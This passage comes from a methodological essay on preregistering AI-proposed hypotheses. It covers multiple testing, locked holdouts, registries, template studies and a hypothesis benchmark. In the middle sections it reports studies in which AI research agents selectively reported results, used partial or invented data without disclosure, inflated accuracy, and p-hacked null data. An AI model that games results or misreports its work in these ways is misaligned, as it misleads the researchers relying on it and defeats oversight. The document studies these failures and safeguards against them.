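| Time | Nearly 400 years at one hospital; a few years with national data |
| Permission | Ethics approval and agreements to share data; no change to anyone's treatment |
| Status | Not testable at one hospital or in either database alone; testable with pooled data |

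## Recording the claim before the data are seen

A completed template does not show that its claim was made before the data were seen, so the record field has to show this. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to search its old records for links between 40 mutations and 25 side effects. Among the 1,000 possible pairs, STK11 loss and severe colitis stand out with a rate ratio of 2. The agent can then fill in every other field to fit this result, predicting a ratio of 1.5 to 3 within 12 months and choosing a decision rule that the result is certain to pass.

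An AI agent can run 1,000 comparisons in an afternoon and write up only the ones that succeed. *ACORN* (2026), a set of reporting norms for AI in research, warns that this speed gives researchers more degrees of freedom.

### What happens when a system tests 1,000 claims

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims are true, and that each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Of the 100 true claims, 80 pass. Of the 900 false claims, 45 pass by chance. The share of passes that are false is therefore

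$$\frac{45}{80 + 45} = 36\%.$$

More than a third of the apparent discoveries are wrong, even though every test worked as designed. The share is higher for a system that proposes fewer true claims. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are true, 8 true claims and about 50 false ones pass, so 86% of the claims that pass are false.

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 claims proposed by AI, and 125 pass with p-values below 0.05. Registering all 1,000 in advance wouldn't change these numbers, but a full log of the attempts would help readers interpret them. If the lab publishes only the 125 passes, readers may assume that about one in 20 is wrong. If they also know that there were 1,000 tests, they can work out that chance alone would produce up to about 50 passes, so as many as 40% of the 125 could be false. Readers could also use the log to recognize a useless system. If all 1,000 claims were false, about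 50 would still pass, and without the other 950 results they would look like discoveries.

Multiplicity correction reduces the number of false passes by making each test stricter. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less severe. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

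$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{1000} \times 0.05,$$

and accepts that claim and all those before it. A lab can also test the 125 passes again on fresh data. The table gives the average result of each approach, assuming test statistics that follow a normal distribution.

| Approach | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80 | 45 | 36% |
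| Bonferroni | 10 | 0.05 | Under 1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 39 | 2 | 4% to 5% |
| Second test on fresh data | 64 | 2 | 3% |

Bonferroni removes almost all the false claims but also loses 90% of the true ones. The second test does best, but it needs another dataset as large as the first.

Both corrections work only if the lab counts every test it ran. If it applies Bonferroni only to the 125 claims it publishes, the threshold becomes 0.0004, and the chance that at least one false claim passes is about 30% instead of the intended 5%.

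The same problem arises when an agent tests one claim in many ways. A tool on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, demonstrates this with a dataset that has no true effect. The tool tried 1,000 of the 25,920 defensible ways to analyse the data, and the lowest p-value was 0.001. It then repeated the search on 200 datasets with no effect, and found a p-value at least that low about 64% of the time. The corrected p-value for the whole search is therefore about 0.64. Someone who saw only the best result could not calculate this, because they would need to know which analyses the tool tried.

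### Evidence that AI agents select their results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run machine-learning studies from the idea to the finished paper. Researchers in this field use validation data to choose between versions of a method and keep separate test data for one final check. If they use the test data to choose, the final score is too optimistic.

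To see which data the systems relied on, the team took five candidate studies from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. At first, the study with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. The team then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored the test data would have kept the same choices.

| Study the system chose | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
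|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on validation data, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data, original test scores | 1.0% | 0% |
| Worst on validation data, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist v2 did so much more. This happened because their design let the component that picks the study to report see the test scores. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering measures. However, both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where deliberate errors in the labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%.

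Those systems used models that are now old, but newer agents also select results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single planned test would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, and the agent with the highest rate 98%. Some agents tried to correct for multiple tests, but this didn't fix the problem because they had already looked at the data when they decided which analyses to count.

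The word "compelling" encourages agents to search, so these rates don't show how often they would mislead someone who gave them a fixed claim to test. The models also behaved differently on real data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

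Agents may respond differently when a user asks openly for p-hacking. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that found no effect. According to the PyPI page, both agents refused an explicit request for significant results. Yet *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites the same study, along with the one by Luo and colleagues, as evidence that AI systems often p-hack without human direction. Both descriptions could be right if agents refuse when a user names p-hacking but still search for significant results when the request sounds legitimate.

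*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested agents that were told to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted the hypothesis. The estimates barely moved. The share significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The first agent mainly changed its conclusions. It didn't relax its criteria, but it planned less explicitly. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post that seems to describe the same experiment, reports that the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90% because the agent left out its decision rule. If so, a template that requires a decision rule would prevent the agent from shifting its verdicts in this way.

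Reviewers can't count on finding selection in the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing beliefs about questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and many of the reports passed a review of their methods.

Logs make selection easier to detect, but detection is still difficult. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check research projects for selection made after the results were known. Half of the projects contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time from the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time with the logs and code. Even then, it missed a third of the projects with selection and wrongly flagged 27% of those without it.

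Some agents have behaved better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects and examined their code and the raw record of their model calls. The reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents replaced their more marketable claims with negative results as the evidence came in. Two projects are too few to show how common this is, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two other case studies that point to selective reporting. The results seem to depend heavily on the model, the request and the design of the system, so a reader of a completed template can't assume that its author made only one attempt.

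### When the data already exist

Thomas and colleagues stress that preregistration protects a study only because the data don't exist yet. But the most practical test of H1 uses existing hospital records, and the date on the template can't show whether somebody looked at them before filling it in.

A language model's training data may also include the results. Suppose a paper from 2023 reports that patients with STK11 loss at one hospital had more colitis. Two years later, a model trained on that paper proposes H1, and a lab registers the claim and tests it on the same hospital's records. Nobody in the lab has looked at the data and the time stamp is genuine, but the claim still comes from the data used to test it. Luo and colleagues consider this kind of contamination almost inevitable with existing datasets, so they invented a task for their experiments, with sequences of coloured shapes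 and hidden rules.

The safest remedy is to use data created after the model finished training and the lab registered the claim. For H1, these would be the records of patients who start treatment after both dates. This would also prevent anyone from adjusting the definition of colitis to fit known cases, but collecting records from 8,000 suitable patients would take years even with national data.

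A locked holdout is faster than collecting new data. Before anyone analyses the records, an independent custodian divides the patients at random into two groups and locks away one group's records. The AI system can explore the other group's records without limit. When it has a claim, it submits a completed template and the analysis code. The custodian time-stamps both, runs the code on the locked records, and returns only the verdict to the system.

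The custodian must also limit how many times a system can use the test data. If the system can keep submitting claims, one will eventually pass by chance. With 20 false claims and independent tests at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Luo and colleagues recommend using test data only once. A custodian who allows more attempts should count them and correct for multiple testing.

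Locking data away also reduces statistical power. If a lab has records for 8,000 patients and locks away half, its chance of detecting a doubling of severe colitis from 0.9% to 1.8% falls from 80% to about 51%. Locking away a random half also doesn't help if the model was trained on a published paper that covered all the records. The record of the claim should therefore include the date the model's training data ends, so that the custodian can lock away the records of patients treated after it.

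If no untouched data are available, Gunsilius and colleagues offer a partial repair. A human analyst can't forget a result and start again, but a lab can reset an agent and replay its work on many random subsets of the data. The lab runs the agent's chosen analysis on each subset to see where the result looks favourable, and checks whether the agent chooses that analysis more often there. The ratio

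$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis} \mid \text{result looks favourable})}{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis})}$$

measures how much the choice depends on the result. By Bayes' rule, a small p-value is λ times as likely among chosen analyses as it would be for an analysis fixed in advance, so the corrected p-value is about λ × *p*. On data about immigration and support for welfare, λ was 2.42 for GPT-6 Luna, even though the agent had explicitly tried to restrain its search. A p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.07 with that correction.

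In simulations, the method brought false-positive rates down to nearly 5%. It requires many runs of the agent, and it can't correct for choices people make. If a researcher reads the first result and rewrites the prompt, replaying the agent won't reproduce that decision.

### Disclosing the pilot runs

Three proposals from 2026 adapt preregistration to research with AI. One, by Vaccaro, covers experiments in which language models are the participants, such as tests of how they negotiate or make moral judgments. Researchers use its template to record the exact version of each model, its settings, the full text of every prompt, and rules for handling refusals. They also record how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether those results influenced the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts in a pilot is legitimate, but readers should know if the researchers registered the only one that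 worked.

Vaccaro's case for the template rests partly on the simulation mentioned earlier, which tested for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. The design combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways to present the number, five questions and two rules for outliers:

$$9 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 2{,}430.$$

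The anchoring index, where 0 means no effect, is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in people. Across the 2,430 versions, it ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that show anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

Some of the spread may reflect real differences in how prone models are to anchoring. To allow for this, the template lets researchers register a whole set of models and prompts, as long as they report the results for all of them. Vaccaro didn't test whether researchers who use the template report more accurate results.

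For AI-proposed hypotheses, pilot history would mean how many claims the system generated, how many it tested and what data it used. A program can record these more reliably than a person can remember them.

### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues address research in which a language model produces the data, for example by judging from food diaries on which day a person ate less. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection here, because a researcher can spend weeks trying prompts on an available model and then register the prompt that gives the desired answer.

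The proposed solution is to register the study before the model it will test is released, so that nobody can tune the prompts to that model. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models, registers them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model that a company releases afterwards. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and should cover what happens if the model gives too many unusable answers.

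The team tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The team treated them all as human-written because they predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, where the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

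On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed on the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed on the diaries. The team also registered its own experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the release of the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20. The genuine effects that the team added to the diary data held up about as well on a new model as in a second test on the same model.

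The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 pairs and no real effect, chance gives 53 or more "second day" answers about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations (24%) crossed the threshold, and 27% of the hacks carried over to the next model, so a prompt that had worked before was hardly more likely than any other to work again. The protocol should achieve this, but it also suggests that many of the "hacks" were random variation. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues say is required for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

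The reviews are more informative because the correct rate for them is zero. About 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that had already worked on the previous model. Some hacks seem to transfer, so the protocol reduces p-hacking without eliminating it. When the team assumed that a researcher would choose the most promising prompt, at least 60% of hacks still failed. With only one company's models, at least 50% failed, though the samples were small.

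Registration requires a short wait for the next qualifying model. The median wait was about 10 days for a random registration date within the study period. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not be enough, because at least one combination still worked on four of the six models released after the registration.

This protocol would help if a language model read doctors' notes to find the cases of colitis, because a lab could otherwise try different prompts until the model found more colitis among patients with STK11 loss. It can't protect a test of H1 that relies on diagnosis codes, because the patients would be the same with a new language model.

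### A registry that machines must write to

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a public, central registry for AI-proposed hypotheses. An AI system would have to submit its hypothesis in a machine-readable format before starting a simulation or an automated laboratory test. People often find preregistration burdensome, but a program can do it with one automatic request. Bisht and colleagues argue that skipping this step would then be a deliberate violation.

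The registry would record failures as well as successes, which would supply the denominator missing from the 1,000-claim example. Developers could also train models on the failures, which scientific papers mostly leave out.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests why one lab's log isn't enough. The team gave 12 models published papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that extended the work. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by a standard measure of diversity, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. Labs that use different models may therefore test much the same claims without knowing it. If 20 labs independently test one false claim at the 5% level, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is again about 64%. The log of a lab that got one would show a single, properly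 registered test, so readers would need a shared registry to find the other 19.

Structured fields would help the registry match duplicate hypotheses such as "STK11 loss raises the rate of severe colitis" and "patients without functional STK11 have more grade 3 bowel inflammation".

Bisht and colleagues haven't built the registry, and they admit that getting everyone to agree and comply would be difficult. A company may not want competitors to read its ideas for drugs. Delayed publication could help, and compliance would be easier to enforce if data custodians and automated laboratories required a registration number for every test. A company that owns both the data and the laboratory could still run tests without registering them.

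### Whether preregistration is worth the trouble

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues, 2020) argues that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory, and that registering a prediction doesn't improve a weak match. It also argues that registration is redundant when the theory is strong, because the researcher then has little freedom to change the prediction.

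The KEAP1 example illustrates the first part of the argument, since registering the STK11 test wouldn't stop the test from supporting the wrong explanation. But an AI system that proposes 1,000 loosely justified claims has no strong theory to limit its choices, so readers depend more on knowing how many it tried. Preregistration can't replace a theory, but it can help readers judge whether a result is just the best of many attempts.

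Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, makes a more technical objection. On Popper's definition, the severity of a test is

$$\frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)},$$

where *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge. In the earlier example with 22 cases per group, a correct claim had an 83% chance of producing a ratio of at least 1.5, compared with 21% for a random claim. If the random claim stands in for background knowledge, the severity is about 4. Nothing in the formula depends on when somebody wrote the hypothesis or why they chose it. Popper relied on other scientists to criticize a biased researcher's theory.

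That reply works better for one theory than for 125 passes from an automated search. Critics have limited time, and testing H1 takes thousands of patients. Without a record of the attempts, critics can't tell which claims deserve a second test.

Rubin accepts that preregistration may help on Deborah Mayo's definition, which takes account of how a researcher selected the result. But many supporters allow researchers to depart from the plan for good reasons, and Rubin argues that this makes the error rate unknown again, because nobody can say how many departures would occur if the study were repeated many times. A lab could avoid the problem by registering the analysis code and letting a program run it unchanged. If the hospital then switches to new diagnosis codes halfway through the study, the code may give a bad answer. The lab should report that answer, correct the code, and treat the corrected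 analysis as exploratory until it passes a test on new data.

Horton and colleagues, quoted by Vaccaro, argue that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. The cost of traditional experiments limits how many versions a researcher can try, and anyone who doubts the result of a cheap experiment can run it again. Jessica (2026) supports part of this in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, noting that it's now trivial to have a coding agent reproduce a paper's analysis and try many variations.

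Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it also makes undisclosed searches easier. Rerunning the published version of an experiment can confirm its result, but can't reveal how many other versions the researcher tried. Testing many variations can reveal that a result is fragile, though busy reviewers may never do it. The objection also applies much better to experiments on language models than to medical research. An agent can reanalyse existing hospital records for a dollar, but collecting data from another 8,000 patients would cost far more.

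Researchers can also game preregistration by exploring the data before registering, or by privately registering many claims and publishing only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues point to existing safeguards against the second practice. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework, another registry, makes registrations public after a delay. An AI system could get around AsPredicted's check by rewording each claim, so a registry for AI systems should count submissions by system and owner as well as compare their text.

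Vaccaro's template counters the first trick by requiring researchers to disclose their earlier attempts and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. Researchers can still lie, but a false statement on a dated form is riskier for them than silence, especially if they also have to share logs. A locked holdout with an independent custodian gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the researchers' honesty.

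For H1, the record could read as follows:

| Item | Entry for H1 |
|---|---|
| Author of the claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Date | 2025, when May and colleagues published it; the full template needs its own time stamp |
| Data in the prompt | 80 letters about imaginary patients |
| Data in training | Unknown; may include papers on STK11, checkpoint inhibitors and colitis |
| Other attempts | At least nine other hypotheses from the same study, none of them tested there |
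| Data for the test | Locked records of patients treated after the end of the model's training data, or future patients |
| Tests allowed | One, with every later analysis labelled exploratory |

The 2025 date covers only H1's original sentence. The follow-up window, the definition of colitis and the threshold of 1.5 were added later, so an analyst who had already seen the hospital's results could have chosen them to fit.

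## What the evidence says about templates and checkability

Most of the case for templates so far rests on reasoning about what people or models can do when a field is missing. Some researchers have also measured what forms achieve, mainly with human authors. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared two of the several preregistration forms on the Open Science Framework (OSF) registry. The structured form has 26 questions, with instructions, about the hypotheses, sample, variables and analysis. The unstructured form requires little more than a statement of whether the researchers have already collected or looked at the data, and they decide what else to include.

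The team drew 53 preregistrations of each type at random and later dropped a structured one because its authors had withdrawn it. Two coders independently scored each preregistration from 0 to 3 on each of 29 researcher degrees of freedom. For example, a plan scores 0 on outliers if it doesn't mention them, 1 if it says only "we will exclude outliers", 2 if it defines an outlier exactly and says what will happen to it, and 3 if it also rules out any other method.

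Averaged over the 29 items, the median structured preregistration scored 0.81 and the median unstructured one 0.57. Bakker and colleagues give the difference as a Cliff's delta of 0.49. This measure imagines drawing one preregistration at random from each group:

$$\delta = P(S > U) - P(S < U),$$

where *S* is the structured one's score and *U* the unstructured one's. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. At 0.49, the structured preregistration wins about three draws out of four. That is a large difference by the usual conventions, but both groups did badly in absolute terms. Even the best structured preregistration scored only 1.47 out of 3.

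The items differed a great deal:

| Choice | Left open, unstructured | Left open, structured | Fully settled, unstructured | Fully settled, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for drawing a conclusion | 85% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Missing data | 81% | 29% | 0% | 6% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% | 9% | 23% |
| Violated statistical assumptions | 96% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
| Direction of the hypothesis | 21% | 35% | 79% | 65% |

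The structured form has questions about the first three choices but not about violated assumptions, and most authors who weren't asked about those assumptions wrote nothing about them. Asking got nearly everyone who used the structured form to write something about the criteria for drawing a conclusion, such as the significance level or whether the test was one-sided, but only a tenth wrote enough to settle what those criteria were. A program that checked only for empty fields would have passed 98% of these entries.

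### Hypotheses that readers can't count

The structured form didn't help with the hypotheses themselves. Scores for whether a hypothesis was stated were 2.02 with the form and 1.98 without it. That isn't surprising, because the team had selected only preregistrations with at least one testable hypothesis. Scores for stating the hypothesis's direction had more room to improve, but they were 1.54 with the form and 1.60 without it, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

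The coders also counted the hypotheses in each preregistration. Their counts agreed for 8 of the 53 unstructured preregistrations and 7 of the 52 structured ones, or 14% overall. One common reason for disagreement was a sentence that named several outcomes, which one coder could read as a single hypothesis and another as three or four.

This is the most worrying number in the study for checkability. If two trained readers can't agree on how many claims a document makes, they can't agree on how many tests to correct for or which results would refute those claims. Agreement on the scores was much higher, at 75%, but slightly lower for the structured form (72%) than for the unstructured one (78%). That difference isn't necessarily a mark against the structured form, since coders can easily agree that information is missing.

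Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, ran into the same problem when they scored 53 preregistrations of gambling research. One preregistration predicted, as a single hypothesis, that people who saw how many prizes were still unclaimed would think they were more likely to win, feel more excited, feel a stronger urge to gamble and buy more scratch cards. It is unclear whether that hypothesis is right if only three of the four happen. About a fifth of the preregistrations bundled their predictions like this. The average preregistration had 4.0 hypotheses if each bundle counted as one and 6.4 if the coders split them up.

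Bakker and colleagues suggest that forms should ask for each hypothesis separately, along with how the researchers will test it. An AI system's template can enforce this by accepting one endpoint, one direction and one decision rule per entry, and by making the system open a new entry for anything else. H1 then gets another field:

| Field | Entry for H1 |
|---|---|
| Number of claims | One: STK11 loss raises the monthly rate of severe colitis |
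| Related claims, each with its own entry | STK11 loss makes checkpoint inhibitors more dangerous; STK11 loss makes doctors stop the drug for good more often |

A program can count the entries, but it can't detect whether a sentence in one of them contains a second claim. Two people counting independently would probably notice.

### How much of the difference is due to the form

The researchers in the OSF study chose their own forms, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Bakker and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because someone who wanted to keep their options open would not preregister. That is a fair point about motives, but the groups may also have differed in diligence, since a person who volunteers to answer 26 questions may be more careful in general.

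A bigger complication is that the structured preregistrations came from a contest. The Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF, offered $1,000 each to as many as 1,000 researchers who preregistered on this form and then published the study. Its staff first checked that each plan included every required answer and was reasonably clear. The preregistrations written on the nearly blank form had no such review, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the structured form from the effect of the review. The coders could also see which form they were scoring.

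For an AI system, the combination of template and checking may be more relevant to test than the template alone, because a model would normally be given a validator along with the template. The contest's staff did roughly what a validator does, checking for missing or unclear answers without judging the quality of the research.

The gambling preregistrations suggest that who writes a preregistration affects its score at least as much as which form they use. The median score was 0.82 on the OSF's structured form and 0.83 on AsPredicted's eight questions, though only five preregistrations used the latter. The 17 that Heirene and colleagues had written themselves averaged 1.27, compared with 0.83 for everyone else's. The highest score by far, 2.64, went to one that two of the team had designed to do well on this scale. Authors who know what the scorers want can therefore score highly. A language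 model with the scoring rules in its prompt has the same advantage, and its scores would be just as hard to interpret.

A longer template seems to do even better. Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller (2025), in *Restriction of researcher degrees of freedom*, scored 103 preregistrations written on PRP-QUANT, an extensive template for quantitative psychology, and found them more restrictive than the 52 structured ones from the OSF. Among the PRP-QUANT preregistrations, the 29 peer-reviewed ones were more restrictive than the other 74.

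These groups weren't random either. The OSF preregistrations date from 2016 and the PRP-QUANT ones from 2022, so psychologists had six years to get better at preregistering. Lakens (2024) adds in *Examining the restrictiveness of the PRP-QUANT Template* that the two researchers who planned the study had declared conflicts of interest involving the template. They submitted their plan for peer review before scoring anything, which limits how much their hopes could influence the result but doesn't correct for the six-year gap.

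### Whether people stick to what they wrote

A precise entry is of little use if the researchers test something else. Heirene and colleagues found 20 articles that reported on the preregistered gambling studies, and 13 of them had undeclared departures from the plan. These were most common in the hypotheses, which differed from the registered ones without explanation in 7 of the 20 articles. They also cite an earlier check of 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, which found at least one undeclared departure in 26.

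PRP-QUANT doesn't seem to have solved the problem of undeclared departures. Of the 19 articles that Spitzer and colleagues could compare with their preregistrations, 14 (74%) had at least one. The rate for the gambling articles was 65%, but the samples are too small to distinguish the two rates. A more detailed plan also creates more opportunities to depart from it.

Departures from a preregistered plan aren't always bad. Heirene and colleagues predicted that gambling preregistrations would score lower than the OSF ones, so they registered one-sided tests. When the scores differed in both directions, they switched to two-sided tests, explained why and published the original results as well. This lets readers judge the decision, which is all preregistration is meant to do.

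AI systems have an advantage over people here. A program can compare the registered fields with those in the final report and flag every change, for 1,000 hypotheses as easily as for one. This only works if the final report uses the same fields, which is a good reason to keep using the template until the end of the project.

Evidence that preregistration changes results is mixed, at least in psychology. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared 193 preregistered studies that had earned a contest prize or a journal badge with 193 related studies that had no preregistration. The preregistered studies had just as many positive results and statistical errors, and their effects were just as large, but they more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed. Heirene and colleagues cite earlier work that found considerably smaller effects in preregistered studies.

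### Disagreement about what a good preregistration contains

These scores depend on what the scorers count. All 105 preregistrations scored 0 for preventing HARKing on the scale Bakker and colleagues used, because none stated explicitly that the confirmatory part of the paper would contain no other outcomes. One reviewer of the PRP-QUANT study called this standard too strict, because nobody can foresee everything they might do and promise not to do it. The PRP-QUANT team kept the score of 3 for comparison with earlier work but planned to treat it as a 2 in the main analysis.

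van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, judge preregistrations by their "producibility", which is whether someone could carry out the study from what the document says. This is close to checkability. After scoring 300 preregistrations, they concluded that many fall short, especially those that used AsPredicted's questions.

Uri Simonsohn, one of AsPredicted's creators, objected on the blog Data Colada. About 85% of the OSF preregistrations in that sample came from the same $1,000 contest, whose staff had screened them for completeness, while nobody had screened the AsPredicted ones. Simonsohn also looked up the lowest-scoring AsPredicted preregistration, which got the equivalent of 8 out of 100. It predicted that circling the word "we" in a text instead of "I" would improve people's memory for where things are, especially among white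 participants. It also gave the outcome measure, the two conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 people, so the score seems harsh, even though it had no rule for exclusions and didn't describe the analysis clearly enough.

The disagreement is partly about what a preregistration can leave out. The scorers marked preregistrations down for omitting details such as the 5% significance level, which almost every behavioural scientist uses and every reader assumes. Simonsohn thinks a preregistration should contain only what helps readers spot p-hacking or HARKing, because people read it alongside the finished paper and rarely finish a long preregistration.

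A hypothesis proposed by AI comes without a finished paper, so the reader has much less context. The point about length still holds, because a laboratory with 125 hypotheses to sort through won't read ten pages on each.

*A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, six essentials for any confirmatory study: the expected pattern of results, the variables, the sample size, the exclusion criteria, the planned analysis and a time stamp. The list keeps information that limits a researcher's choices and leaves out information that only explains them. Of 146 preregistrations behind articles that psychologists in German-speaking countries published in 2020, 53% had all six. The coders marked each item only as present or absent, so 53% is a generous estimate of how many specified all six well. Preregistrations were no more complete for articles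 in journals with a higher impact factor or stricter transparency policies.

The team also rescored the 105 OSF preregistrations on the six essentials, and the difference between the structured and unstructured forms disappeared. The two results can both be true because most people who preregister mention the basics whichever form they use, and a detailed form mainly adds things they would otherwise forget, such as what to do about missing data. Whether the form looks useful therefore depends on which items are scored. The team says it settled on the six items only after the coding had shown problems with its original, longer list. The latest version of PRP-QUANT, Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PRP-QUANT Template V4*, similarly marks a minimum set of items with a star, though it recommends completing every applicable item.

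A hypothesis template could have a short set of core fields required for every AI-proposed hypothesis, and further fields for hypotheses that someone intends to test. Anyone evaluating the template should score how precise the entries are. Language models rarely leave a required field blank, so counting completed fields would give almost every hypothesis full marks.

### Scoring complete claims automatically

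With AI systems, researchers can go further and check whether the completed claims are true. *Searching for What Matters*, from October 2026, does this with a benchmark called OpenHypBench. A system receives a large table of data and one outcome, such as whether customers leave a shop, and has to find out what drives it. Nobody tells the system which variables matter or how many effects there are. It must state each hypothesis as

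$$h = (X_h, \psi, d, c, m_h),$$

where *X*ₕ is the set of variables involved, *ψ* the structure of the relationship, *d* its direction, *c* the condition or group it applies to, and *m*ₕ the size of the effect. One example in the paper is that for all customers, going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the probability of leaving by six percentage points.

H1 would fill most of this template. The variable is STK11 loss, the direction is an increase, and the condition is a KRAS mutation and treatment with a checkpoint inhibitor. But Gemini gave no size, so OpenHypBench couldn't score H1 as written.

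The data are artificial. The team took the column names and value ranges of 15 real datasets, from census records to health surveys, and invented 351 causal mechanisms to generate new rows. Each table has 53 to 65 variables and one million to ten million rows. Some variables are decoys that correlate with a real cause but have no effect of their own.

Because the team knows the model behind each table, it can test a hypothesis by experiment. For the shopping example, the evaluator would set the time since the last purchase to more than 47 days for simulated customers, then to fewer, and compare how many leave. The evaluator runs each test on 60,000 paired samples and compares the result with the claimed structure, direction, condition and size. A system therefore can't pass by finding a correlation that a decoy produces.

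The team reports three scores. Precision is the share of a system's distinct hypotheses that the simulated experiments support. Recall is the share of the planted mechanisms that the system found. A system could get high precision by proposing one safe claim, or high recall by proposing thousands, so F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

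The best system was the team's own, HypAgent. The table also gives its scores after the team removed each of its main steps in turn:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code, which can analyse the whole table | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Language model that sees summaries and 1,000 rows, without running code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| HypAgent without triage | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
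| HypAgent without residualization | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| HypAgent without refinement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Triage picks the most promising of six broad ideas, such as "the time since the last purchase matters". Residualization subtracts what the accepted hypotheses already explain, so the search moves on to something new. In refinement, the model turns the broad idea into a complete claim by writing and running code on the full data to look for thresholds, subgroups and variables that change the effect. The system then recomputes the direction of the effect, adjusts for the 12 variables most closely correlated with the supposed cause, and rejects the claim if the remaining effect is less than about two percentage points.

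Dropping refinement lowered F1 by 0.34, far more than dropping either of the other steps, and HypAgent then did worse than a language model that couldn't run any code. Refinement fills in the details of claims and also throws out claims that the data don't support. Removing both at once can't show which mattered more, so the result doesn't establish that making claims specific makes them true. The benchmark also requires complete claims, so a system that stops at "the time since the last purchase matters" is bound to fail.

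### Valid entries and false claims

All the hypotheses in these experiments went through the evaluator without formatting problems, but more than half of HypAgent's and more than two thirds of Claude Code's were false. The Cell Painting audit had already shown that a model can satisfy a strict schema every time. OpenHypBench adds a count of how many well-formed claims are wrong.

HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 planted mechanisms. In 53 of these cases, it never found the variable. In the other 119 (69% of the misses), it found a relevant variable but described the effect wrongly, with the wrong structure in 87 cases and the wrong size in 32. A format that required only variables would have hidden most of these failures.

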